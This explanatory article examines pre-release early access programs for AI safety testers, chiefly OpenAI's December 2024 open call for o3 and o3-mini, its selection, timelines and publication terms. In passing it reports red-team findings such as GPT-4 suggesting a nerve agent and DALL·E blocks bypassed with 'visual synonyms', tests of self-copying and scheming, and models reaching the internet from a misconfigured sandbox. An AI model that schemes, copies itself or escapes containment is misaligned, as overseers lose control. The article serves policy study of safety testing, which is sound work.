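# Early access programs that let safety researchers apply to test AI models before release

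## What is an early access call, and how does it differ from other outside testing?

An early access call, or open call, is an AI developer's public invitation for researchers to apply to test a model before its release. The clearest example is *Early access for safety testing*, which OpenAI posted on December 20, 2024, the day it previewed its o3 and o3-mini models. OpenAI offered safety researchers a chance to try its next frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Outsiders had already been testing unreleased models for almost three years, but mostly because developers had sought out the testers.

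### Between training and release

Developers usually train a language model in two stages, first to predict the next word in a huge collection of internet text, and then, using further data and human ratings, to produce answers people prefer. Months can pass between training and release. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, and came out in March 2023. In between, OpenAI measured what the model could do, asked people to attack it, and kept changing it in response.

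Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they build it, and these may differ a good deal from what the public eventually gets. OpenAI compared two versions of GPT-4 in its system card, a document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests at release. The early version followed instructions but had fewer safeguards, meaning measures that stop harmful use, than the launch version. OpenAI found a higher risk that the early version would help someone plan an attack or find websites that sell illegal goods. Some safeguards are built into the model, as when a developer trains it to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside it, such as filters that flag dangerous text and monitoring that catches abusive accounts.

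The usefulness of a finding can depend on which version of a model the tester gets. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and gather money and other resources without human help, and found it ineffective at this. But ARC had only early versions and could not fine-tune them (train them further for the task). The version OpenAI released was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts, which addressed some of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI conceded that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the final model before anyone could judge the risk reliably.

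Testing only the final version also has a drawback. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, explain that early access, before safeguards are added, shows a developer the underlying risk while there is still time to plan for it. However, some results will be obsolete by launch. OpenAI has sometimes spread the testing out for this reason. Its *GPT-4o System Card* describes outside testers working with snapshots from several stages of training and safeguard development.

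### Why outsiders want in before launch

The most obvious reason to test a model before release is that the findings can still change it. For *OpenAI's red team*, published in the Financial Times, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of GPT-4's outside testers. One was Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, who connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. He used it to suggest a new nerve agent, and it found a place to make the compound. OpenAI used the testers' findings to retrain GPT-4 before the launch. Ahmad and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, describe a similar case with the image generator DALL·E. Testers got past its block on sexual images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like the forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened the block before release. It is harder to say how often outside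 findings lead to such changes, because a company writing about its own testing will naturally pick cases that ended well.

The other reason is technical. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that anyone who waits for the public version has to work through its safeguards, which can hide what the model can do. The public version's rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send, may also leave a tester with too few runs for a statistically sound result.

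A developer can give testers early access to a model and still leave its safeguards on. Google DeepMind did this with Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post that compared developers' public statements about outside testing. Testers got only safety-trained versions of both models, and for 1.0 Ultra the filters stayed on as well.

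Developers have reasons to limit early access. The same post lists release dates, unannounced features and demonstrations of the model misbehaving as things an outsider might leak. Charnock and colleagues add the theft of trade secrets and the staff time needed to supervise outsiders, though they think companies can manage both with methods that other industries already use. Ahmad and colleagues raise a problem of fairness, since a tester who also does research or runs a business gets a head start on everyone else.

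A model can pose risks both before and after launch. Heather Frase, who tested whether GPT-4 could assist crime, told Murgia that systems behave differently once people are using them, so testing has to continue after launch. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that a model can do serious damage inside the company building it, long before any release. If that is right, a test in the last weeks before launch comes too late for some of the worst cases.

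### The routes in

Outsiders can test a developer's models in five main ways, which differ in how they divide control. Bug bounties count as one of the five because they are open to volunteers, although they don't have to involve an unreleased model.

| Route | Who chooses the tester? | Who sets the question? | Who pays? | Who receives the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner evaluator | The developer, which approaches an organization directly | The developer and evaluator agree on a risk; the evaluator brings its own methods | The developer offers payment or free use of the model; some evaluators decline | The developer, then the public after the developer's review |
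| Government institute | The developer and the government, by voluntary agreement | The institute, often with national security in mind | The government, as the testers' employer | The developer and government agencies |
| Recruited red teamer | The developer | Mostly the developer | The developer, for time worked | The developer, which may publish a selection |
| Bug bounty | Testers volunteer, under the developer's rules | The developer, by stating which faults earn a reward | The developer, for accepted reports | The developer |
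| Open call | Researchers apply and the developer selects | The researcher, within broad themes | OpenAI's 2024 announcement promised no fee | The developer, and other researchers if the terms allow publication |

Partner evaluators are specialist organizations such as METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and SecureBio, which tests biological risks. They get some of the deepest access. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it gave them early checkpoints of GPT-5, in some cases both with and without safeguards, and let several of them read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI also reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of o3. So o3, the model at the center of the 2024 open call, also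 went through this more established channel.

The developer keeps a good deal of control in exchange for giving access. OpenAI requires partner evaluators to sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews what they publish for confidentiality and accuracy before approving it. It offers to pay all of them, and the payment never depends on the result. In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, the AI Evaluator Forum asks every frontier developer to keep payment independent of results.

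In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the Forum's members share board members, former employers and funders, and that much of the money comes from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk. These ties suggest that a fairly small circle of people decides which questions are worth asking, though they don't prove that anyone has softened a finding.

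This route has been changing quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors the next month, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. These arrangements let a few chosen organizations see much more, but they don't help researchers whom no developer has chosen.

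Government institutes can bring classified knowledge that private testers lack. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) reports that the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had done more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and evaluators from across the government may take part. But developers can still refuse access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, September 2026) relayed reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models.

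Recruited red teamers are usually individuals whom the developer hires for their knowledge of a subject such as chemistry or elections. They deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its faults. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI runs a red teaming campaign. Its staff generally choose the initial risks to test, since they know the model best at that point. They also choose which version the testers will see, write the instructions, and usually ask for findings in a set format. The testers may then broaden the plan, and in exploratory work OpenAI often lets them try what they like.

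Unlike an early access call, a bug bounty starts with the developer describing a fault, then paying whoever demonstrates it. This works well for known concerns but poorly for those nobody has yet described.

### From hired experts to applications

OpenAI brought in outside experts to test DALL·E 2 in early 2022, according to its paper *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). It began recruiting for GPT-4 that August and eventually engaged more than 50 people, from fields including cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law and education. Each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, Murgia reported, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. If those figures held for 50 testers, the testing took between 500 and 2,000 hours and cost at most about $200,000 in fees.

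OpenAI acknowledged that the testers it picked tended to have advanced degrees or industry experience, and typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought this had probably affected how they probed the model's politics and values. It also suspected that its way of finding testers favored risks already "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

The testers' experience supports this. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African in the group, told Murgia that the model at one point answered as though it were a white person talking to him. Roya Pakzad, who studies technology and human rights, tested GPT-4 in Farsi as well as English and found that it made up more names, numbers and events in Farsi, which a group without a Farsi speaker would have missed.

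OpenAI then let people apply to become testers through its Red Teaming Network, which it launched on September 19, 2023 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI seeks diverse group of domain experts*, 2023). It took applications until December 1. OpenAI (2023) asked for expertise in a relevant field and no conflicts of interest, and gave weight to applicants from varied and underrepresented backgrounds. It did not require technical ability. OpenAI would pay members for any project they joined, at a rate it did not state, and members might work as little as five hours a year. They would work under non-disclosure agreements, and their work might stay confidential indefinitely.

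OpenAI called this an "open call" too, but joining the network did not give members access to any particular model. Applicants offered their expertise, and OpenAI would later contact some members when it had a suitable project, which might involve a model already on the market.

By 2024 the pool of individual testers had grown, and more than 100 outsiders, who spoke 45 languages between them, tested GPT-4o. Independent organizations that test for dangerous capabilities had more trouble getting access. *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators* found only one recent case of a developer giving such an organization access before deployment. METR got access to OpenAI's o1-mini in late August 2024 and to o1-preview in early September, but had less than two weeks to test either, based on the dates collected in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

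### What an open call adds

OpenAI's December 2024 call changed what outside researchers could contribute by inviting them to build new tests of dangerous capabilities or to demonstrate, under controlled conditions, how a reasoning model could cause serious harm. OpenAI named some existing studies as examples but otherwise let applicants choose the subject. It said the program would add to its existing safety tests and red teaming, not replace them.

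An early access call differs from red teaming in degree, since hired testers were often free to explore too. But they started from fields where OpenAI had already decided to look for risks. A developer bases its list of risks on its earlier models, its policies and the people it already talks to, so the list leaves out any danger that hasn't come up through one of them. An applicant can propose testing for such a danger. The applicant might be a graduate student with an unusual test or a specialist in a field the company hadn't thought to recruit from.

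OpenAI still chose among the applications, so an applicant with an unfamiliar idea had to persuade the same company that had overlooked it. This is a real limit, but a milder one than it may seem, because an open call only requires the developer to recognize a good question, which is much easier than thinking of one.

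## What did OpenAI offer in December 2024, and how were applicants selected?

OpenAI announced its open call on the last of the "12 Days of OpenAI", a series of daily launches. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, began the livestream by saying that the public would not get o3 or o3-mini that day, but researchers could apply to test them. He called this a new part of OpenAI's safety testing procedure, according to Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, an automatic transcript of the broadcast.

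The written call was more modest. In it, OpenAI said the program would not replace its formal testing, which meant it could launch a model while the volunteers were still working. Had their work been part of the formal testing, the company would presumably have wanted their results before deciding to launch.

### The work OpenAI wanted

Applicants could propose to build evaluations, which are repeatable tests of what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI welcomed tests of abilities that people already worried about and of possible new ones, provided they had significant implications for safety or security. It encouraged applicants to start from a threat model, an account of how a specific ability or tendency could cause concrete harm. For example, a chemistry quiz would be more useful if its author could explain which step toward a weapon each question represented.

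The alternative was a controlled demonstration of how a reasoning model could cause significant harm without further safeguards. OpenAI asked applicants to concentrate on scenarios that were impossible with the models and tools already in wide use. This condition was demanding because researchers had to show that existing models failed at the same task, and applicants had to choose a scenario before using the new model. Outsiders knew little about the model beyond the scores OpenAI showed on the livestream. o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which every other model scored below 2%. That score suggested a big jump in reasoning, but applicants couldn't tell from it which new harms to look for.

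Researchers could also most easily show what a model can do without safeguards if they had a version without them, but OpenAI didn't promise one. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) offered researchers access through the API, the interface that lets a program send requests to a model. The terms do not mention a version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI later gave some of its partner evaluators such a version.

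OpenAI named three existing studies as examples of what it had in mind:

- A comparison of AI agents with human experts at AI research, by METR. In one task, the agent has to make an operation on a graphics chip run faster.
- Apollo Research's tests for scheming, in which a model receives a goal and the testers watch whether it deceives people in order to reach it.
- AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures how harmful AI agents can be.

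METR and Apollo Research were already testing OpenAI's models as partner evaluators, so these examples would have been hard for a newcomer to match. All three also concern models acting as agents, which carry out tasks step by step instead of only answering questions. None resembles, for example, a test of medical advice in Farsi.

In practice OpenAI seems to have been more flexible. On the livestream, a presenter invited applicants to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. OpenAI also accepted at least one team whose tests had nothing to do with agents. That team, from Mondragon University and the University of Seville in Spain, sent o3-mini thousands of unsafe requests and checked whether it refused (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025, *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*).

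### Six weeks for o3-mini, seventeen for o3

Researchers had three weeks to apply, from December 20, 2024 to January 10, 2025. That period included 13 working days after the announcement day, not counting Christmas Day and New Year's Day.

OpenAI said on the livestream that outside testing of o3-mini would start that day, with o3 to follow. Willison (2024) recorded in *Live blog* that Altman planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January and the full o3 "shortly after that." OpenAI released o3-mini on schedule but did not release o3 until mid-April, with the post *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*.

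| | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | January 31, 2025 | April 16, 2025 |
| Opening of the call to release | 42 days | 117 days |
| Application deadline to release | 21 days | 96 days |
| Earliest possible start of testing | December 20 | "Several weeks" after December 20 |

OpenAI's selection process reduced the time available for testing. OpenAI reviewed applications as they came in, so a researcher who applied on the first afternoon and was accepted immediately could have had almost six weeks with o3-mini, most of it over the holidays. A researcher who applied on the last day had at most three weeks, or two if OpenAI took a week to decide. Arrieta and colleagues ran their first tests on January 21, ten days before the launch.

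OpenAI probably had to review applications on a rolling basis to meet this schedule. It also runs a Researcher Access Program, which gives researchers credit to spend on its public models. It reviews applications to that program every three months, and successful applicants may then wait up to four weeks for their credit. At that pace, o3-mini would have been released before most of the testers got access.

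The testing window for o3 is harder to work out. OpenAI warned on the application form that the model would not be available for several weeks. If that meant three to six weeks, testing could have begun between January 10 and January 31, 75 to 96 days before the release. Nobody applying in December could have planned on that much time. Going by Altman's "shortly after", an applicant might have guessed that o3 would come out by the end of February, and so expected four to seven weeks of testing. Even when o3-mini came out, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, wrote in *o3-mini Early Days* that the release of o3 would "probably happen soon". OpenAI has not said whether anyone from the open call received o3 before its release. In the terms, it mentioned "forthcoming frontier models" but named only o3-mini.

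For o3-mini, successful applicants got a head start of at most six weeks. On January 31, OpenAI opened the model to ChatGPT users, including those on the free plan. ChatGPT access was still poorly suited to large studies. Plus subscribers could send 150 messages a day, so a test of 10,000 prompts would take more than two months. API access began the same day, but only for selected developers in the higher usage tiers. Researchers outside those tiers could therefore still benefit from the early access program, even if their work wouldn't be ready before the launch.

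### The form and the missing criteria

VentureBeat's *OpenAI confirms new frontier models o3 and o3-mini* has the fullest description of the application form. Applicants listed their research focus and past experience and linked to their published papers and their code on GitHub. They also chose between o3 and o3-mini and explained what they planned to do with the model.

OpenAI has not said what criteria it used or how it weighed the answers. It has also not published the number of applicants or places, or a list of the people it accepted, so nobody outside the company can calculate an acceptance rate. Successful applicants don't seem to know much more, as Arrieta and colleagues write only that their team "was selected".

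Neither model's system card mentions the program, though the one for o3-mini does cover other testing by outsiders. In it, OpenAI (2025) thanks 31 red teamers by name, none of them from the Spanish team, and one organization, Gray Swan AI. Gray Swan runs the Arena, a website where people compete to break models' safeguards. A near-final version of o3-mini went up there on January 4, while researchers could still apply for early access. OpenAI reports that users' attacks on o3-mini succeeded 3.6% of the time on average, about as often as on o1-mini and GPT-4o and nearly twice as often as on o1.

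OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes outside assessments by METR, Apollo Research and the cybersecurity evaluator Pattern Labs, along with early access for the American and British government institutes. OpenAI gave the same names when the Future of Life Institute asked who had tested o3 before release, but it introduced the three private organizations with "such as", so there may have been others.

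These omissions don't prove that OpenAI ignored what its volunteers found. It may have regarded their work as research to benefit the whole field, and much of the written call reads that way. Some of the work may also have come too late to include. Arrieta and colleagues were still running tests on January 29, and OpenAI dated the o3-mini system card January 31.

The lack of criteria is harder to justify, because OpenAI has explained elsewhere how it chooses people. For o3-mini, it asked ten experts to test whether the model could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. A contractor called Scale recruited them, and OpenAI reports that they were screened, trained on its risk levels and given a 20-question quiz before they began. *Life sciences access*, OpenAI's application page for a later model called GPT-Rosalind, lists the principles the company uses to judge applicants, such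 as a clear public benefit and strong safety oversight. OpenAI could easily have put a similar paragraph on the early access page.

### Who was likely to get in

Because OpenAI chose the testers itself, it could have excluded its critics. There is no sign that it did, but this would be hard to detect because OpenAI kept both its selection criteria and its rejections private. Rejected applicants can't tell whether their proposal was weak or OpenAI didn't want the research done. For this reason, some researchers have proposed that an independent body select the applicants.

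The form probably favored people who had already published. Academics and professional evaluators could fill it with links, while a nurse or a police officer with a good idea for a test might have had nothing to put there. Boru Gollo, the Nairobi lawyer who tested GPT-4, found a fault unrelated to writing code. OpenAI had other programs for people without a research record. The Red Teaming Network was open to them, but its members had to wait for an invitation. OpenAI was especially keen to have early-stage researchers with little money in its Researcher Access Program, but the program offered at most $1,000 of credit, and only for models that were already public.

 

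Teams that already had testing tools had an advantage under this timetable. Arrieta and colleagues had already built their testing software and had generated more than a third of their prompts in November, before OpenAI announced the program. A group starting from nothing on December 20 had to think of a danger to test for, write an application over Christmas, wait for an answer, and then build and run the test before the end of January. A study with human volunteers would have been even harder, because universities usually require ethics approval first.

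OpenAI wanted new tests for new abilities, but its timetable favored researchers who already had tests. The developers of existing tests know how earlier models scored, so they can quickly spot a change. However, those tests are mostly designed to detect harms that people had thought of before o3 existed.

News of the call also spread unevenly. Woods copied it to a forum the same day, in *o3 is not being released to the public* (2024), because she hadn't seen OpenAI post it there. She had no connection with the company and offered to delete her post if OpenAI wanted to write its own. A researcher who took that Christmas off and didn't follow OpenAI's product launches could easily have missed the application period.

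### Why OpenAI had to screen people

OpenAI was inviting strangers to find out how an unreleased model could cause serious harm, and some of the people most interested in doing this could not be trusted with the findings. An applicant's published research is a crude check on their intentions, but it is quick to read and hard to fake in three weeks.

Even experienced testers can make dangerous mistakes. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, one of its outside cybersecurity testers, had misconfigured a test environment that was meant to be isolated, and the models were able to reach the public internet. This is a stronger argument for checking how applicants plan to contain a model than for looking at their papers, but VentureBeat's account of the form mentions no question about containment.

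OpenAI also had no time to train anyone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI co-founded, argues that outside assessors are valuable for their independence, specialized expertise and fresh perspective. An amateur might offer independence and a fresh perspective, but would be more likely to raise false alarms, which OpenAI's staff would have to check in the last weeks before a launch.

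These reasons made some screening reasonable, but they didn't require secrecy about how many people applied or were accepted. A malicious applicant would have learned very little from a short statement of the criteria.

### Whether researchers should help

Mowshowitz, who is often critical of OpenAI, gave the company his "sincere thanks" for the public testing phase and for featuring it prominently in the announcement. He also approved of releasing o3-mini first, because the public's use of the smaller model would show testers what to look for in the larger one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, objected to the timing, saying that a model this capable needed safety testing while it was still in training.

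Some people in AI safety thought researchers shouldn't help OpenAI at all. The essay *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* includes an earlier complaint to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, for listing jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic as AI safety work. The complaint was that OpenAI's push to build ever larger models had led Google and others to copy it, and that safety advisers shouldn't support companies in such a race. Volunteer testers differ from employees in that they have no salary to lose and no product to ship. But part of the objection still applies to them, because a company can cite its outside testers as evidence of responsibility whatever it does with their findings.

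Altman's remarks on the livestream gave the objectors some support. After stating the launch dates, he said that the more people helped with safety testing, the more surely OpenAI could meet those dates, which implies that volunteers were helping the company release its models on time.

Mowshowitz encouraged people to apply, though he saw an obvious case against helping OpenAI, particularly with making its models better at coding. He also mentioned "decision theoretic considerations" without explaining them. He may have meant that a company has less reason to behave well if safety researchers will help it however it behaves. He thought the case for taking part was stronger here because the work was purely for safety, everyone gains when such testing is thorough, and testers could use their access for good research of their own.

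OpenAI had said its formal testing would go ahead with or without volunteers, so one researcher's refusal was unlikely to delay either model, and that researcher would have lost the chance to find something. A large, public refusal might have embarrassed the company, but nobody seems to have organized one. A more persuasive objection to volunteering is that it lends OpenAI credibility, though a tester can reduce this effect by publishing criticism. OpenAI states in the o3-mini system card that taking part in testing "is not an endorsement" of its deployment plans or policies.

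## What could applicants publish, and on what terms?

On paper, a volunteer who found a fault in o3-mini was freer to publish it than METR or Apollo Research would have been. OpenAI's short set of special terms for the early access program did not cover publication. But testers also had to accept OpenAI's standard contract for business customers, and its confidentiality clause leaves some doubt about what they could reveal before the launch.

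### The special terms

OpenAI let testers use the model only for safety research and forbade them to share their access. This partly addressed the unfairness of early access, since a start-up could not use it to begin building a product before its competitors. OpenAI did not define "safety research", so it could decide whether a study of the model's medical errors, for example, would count.

OpenAI classed the program as a beta service, which it could change, interrupt or cancel, and it could withdraw any feature without notice. If it replaced the model with a new version partway through a test, the results from before and after might not be comparable. The special terms also would not have stopped OpenAI from cutting off a tester whose results it disliked. Ordinary business customers had more protection, because OpenAI could suspend them only for certain reasons, such as a security risk,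 and promised to make reasonable efforts to warn them first.

OpenAI reserved the right to read testers' prompts and the model's answers to enforce the terms, so it could see a finding before the tester had written it up. Under the standard contract, OpenAI could not use this material to improve its services. This matters to test designers because a test measures very little once a model has trained on its questions.

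Feedback had no such protection. Testers didn't have to give any, but if they did, OpenAI could use it without restriction. If a team sent in its full list of test questions as feedback, those questions might have ended up in the next model's training data. Sending a summary with a few examples would have been safer.

The strictest terms concerned training. Testers could not distill the model (train another model to imitate it) or use its answers to train any model. This ruled out an obvious safety project, which is to collect a model's harmful answers and train a filter to recognize them. OpenAI's ordinary customers, by contrast, could use answers to train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, as long as they didn't distribute it.

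OpenAI also banned attempts to extract its technology. It didn't say whether that included getting the model to reveal its hidden reasoning, which can be the best evidence that a model is deceiving someone. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) are more explicit and bar users from bypassing safeguards to extract "protected reasoning".

OpenAI set no embargo, did not ask to see drafts and did not require researchers to report their findings. In principle, a researcher could have published a serious flaw without telling OpenAI about it. These terms fit the call's stated purpose, though the lack of a reporting requirement seems strange in a program for finding dangers. OpenAI hoped the work would "contribute to the frontier of safety research more broadly", and secret findings would do little to achieve that. The special terms also lacked a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or suspend researchers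 who test a model in good faith.

### The standard contract

OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) applied wherever the special terms didn't cover an issue. They did not ban testing the model or publishing the results, and they gave customers ownership of the answers they received. They also incorporated several other policies, two of which helped researchers.

One was the usage policy. In the 2024 wording, which WiredWhite reproduces, OpenAI told customers not to circumvent its safeguards, except for research that followed its publication policy. In that policy, the *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomed research papers, especially those that helped people understand weaknesses and safety problems in its models. It asked researchers to report any safety or security issue immediately, but worded this as a request rather than a requirement. In one version, it said researchers could give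 advance notice of a paper but that this was "not required".

The confidentiality clause is harder to interpret. It covers technical information that one side discloses and the other should reasonably understand to be confidential, which could include the abilities of an unreleased model. It also covers "Customer Content", OpenAI's name for a customer's prompts and the answers to them. That part is probably meant to protect customers from OpenAI, since it would be odd if people could not quote answers they owned. But OpenAI wrote the clause for products already on sale, and a cautious university lawyer might have advised waiting until the launch to publish. Much of the problem would then disappear, because the clause exempts information that is generally available.

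Prompts could not contain information that needs a government license for export, which could keep people testing for weapons risks from including some technical details of weapons. Customers also agreed to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brought a claim over their prompts.

So a tester could attack the model's safeguards and publish a paper after the launch without asking anyone. Publishing before the launch was probably allowed too, but this was less clear. OpenAI may also have sent successful applicants further rules, since the contract covers any written guidelines from OpenAI.

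OpenAI never listed the people it accepted. This may be partly because it had agreed, in one clause, not to use a customer's name publicly without written approval, though it could have asked for that approval.

### A report before the launch

At least one team did not wait for the model's release to write up its results. Arrieta and colleagues dated their report January 29, 2025, the day their test runs ended and two days before OpenAI released o3-mini. They reported how often the beta version gave unsafe answers. They also disclosed that OpenAI's API had blocked many of their prompts, apparently before these reached the model, and that they didn't know whether the public version would have the same filter. They recommended that OpenAI run the blocked prompts again if it didn't.

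This is good evidence that OpenAI did not require every tester to stay silent until the launch. It is weaker evidence of how much criticism OpenAI would have tolerated, because the team concluded that o3-mini seemed safer than earlier models.

### What partner evaluators agree to

OpenAI's partner evaluators work under much tighter rules. OpenAI published excerpts from some of their contracts in November 2025. One lets the evaluator use its work for noncommercial research and academic papers, but requires OpenAI's written approval before each publication. OpenAI's confidential information includes its unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the evaluator discovers by using them.

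A model counts as unreleased if it isn't publicly available on the planned publication date, so many findings stop being confidential at launch. However, the definition also covers individual "versions and snapshots" of a model. The public never gets most early checkpoints or versions whose safeguards OpenAI has removed, so findings about them could stay confidential long after launch. Another excerpt limits confidentiality to two years, except for trade secrets, and a frontier model is usually obsolete by then.

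METR tells its readers about this review. Its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, opens with a note that OpenAI's "comms and legal team required review and approval" of the text. METR (2026) put the same note on its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lawyers have good reason to check a report for trade secrets. The communications team's involvement is more worrying, because its job is to protect the company's reputation.

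In return, METR received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own coding tools. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI gave METR assurances, including that it had shared any technique it knew of that would drastically improve performance. METR estimated that this model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 42 minutes. That estimate would have been too low if OpenAI had withheld such a technique, and METR could not verify that it hadn't. OpenAI also shared confidential information that METR used to check its forecast of how capable later models might become.

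A volunteer from the open call, by contrast, could publish freely but had far less access. Arrieta and colleagues set out to test the model, but they couldn't switch off the filter that blocked their prompts, so they ended up testing OpenAI's whole system.

Developers have good reasons to review a report before publication, such as correcting mistakes, protecting trade secrets and removing details that would help someone build a weapon. But they can also use the review to delay an unwelcome report or tone it down, and an evaluator who wants access to the next model has a reason to agree to the changes or delay.

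It is hard to know how often this happens. When a reader asked about METR's report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted: details of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI on August 1. Sato wrote that none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone. His account deserves some weight because the list is specific and a false one would damage METR's reputation. But it covers only a report that was published, and outsiders cannot count the reports that an evaluator abandoned or OpenAI refused to approve.

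Sato also thought the review was reasonable because METR had not intended the report as formal oversight. But if a government relied on such reports to decide whether a company could release a model, it would be hard to justify giving that company a veto over the text.

METR has since tried to separate what it tells companies from what it tells the public. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote each company a private report. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The people who can fix a problem therefore hear about it in full, but the public may get a conclusion without the best evidence for it, which makes an unwelcome conclusion easier to dismiss.

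### Safe harbor and independent selection

Other researchers have proposed rules that would make testers less dependent on a developer's goodwill. The most detailed proposal is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). It mainly covers models already on the market, which anyone with an account can test, though doing so may break the terms of service.

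The developer can then close the researcher's account or, at least in theory, sue. Longpre and colleagues point to two American laws a company could use. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorized access to a computer, and part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits over bypassing technical protections. They don't cite a case of an AI developer suing a safety researcher, but they note that when the New York Times sued OpenAI, the company accused the newspaper of hacking ChatGPT to gather evidence.

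Account suspensions are a more immediate problem. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing work in the public interest. Midjourney, an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether it plagiarized other people's images. The lost subscriptions can cost hundreds of dollars. Longpre and colleagues admit that their evidence comes partly from informal conversations with people who had chosen to do this kind of research, and that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Even so, a researcher whose other projects depend on the same account might reasonably avoid tests that could get it suspended.

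They ask developers for a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal one, a developer would not sue researchers who follow its published rules for reporting flaws, and would not be the sole judge of whether they had acted in good faith. Under the technical one, it would not suspend those researchers' accounts, and would give them a proper appeal if it did so by mistake.

One objection is that criminals could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that criminals would gain nothing, because the protection would apply only to people who could show afterward that they had followed the rules. This is a good reply for a public model, which criminals can already use. It is less convincing for an unreleased model with no safeguards, where somebody has to check testers in advance because finding out later that one was malicious doesn't undo the harm.

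Longpre and colleagues would prefer that outside organizations approve applicants instead of the developer. They had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped researchers get into its programs, and that people without connections might never hear back. They suggest giving the job to universities, nonprofits or the National AI Research Resource, a US program that shares computing power and data with researchers. Each organization would receive its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. Meta had already tried something similar with its social media data, using the University of Michigan as the intermediary.

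Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this would not completely solve the problem, because a developer could still choose only friendly organizations as partners. For companies that won't give up control at all, they suggest clear selection criteria, a deadline for replies and a reason for each rejection. OpenAI published none of these for its 2024 call.

The last part of the proposal is coordinated disclosure, a practice from computer security. A researcher reports a flaw promptly and keeps the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days, while the company fixes it. That wait would have been long for an open call. If Arrieta and colleagues had reported everything on January 29 and then waited 90 days, they would have published on April 29, almost three months after o3-mini came out and nearly two weeks after o3. For an unreleased model, it might make more sense to end the wait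 at launch, when the public starts to bear the risk. An exception would be an attack method that also works on models people already use.

### How developers responded

Developers adopted parts of this. OpenAI read an early draft of the paper and extended its existing safe harbor for security researchers to some academic research on model safety. Some early access testers may therefore have had protection that their special terms didn't mention. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) describes how two other companies responded. Cohere allowed customers to attack its models if they disclosed flaws properly, but made no explicit legal promise. Anthropic started a bug bounty for jailbreaks that work across many dangerous topics.

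More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support of a safe harbor in March 2024. Klyman and colleagues still found that none of the seven developers they studied offered comprehensive protection. They want governments to require this protection if companies won't adopt it voluntarily, and point out that the European Union already protects independent research on social media platforms.

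In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbor for AI research, which protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it. According to CyberScoop, it covers AI safety and unintended behavior as well as security. This addresses one of the main complaints of Klyman and colleagues, who had found that existing protections applied almost entirely to traditional security flaws.

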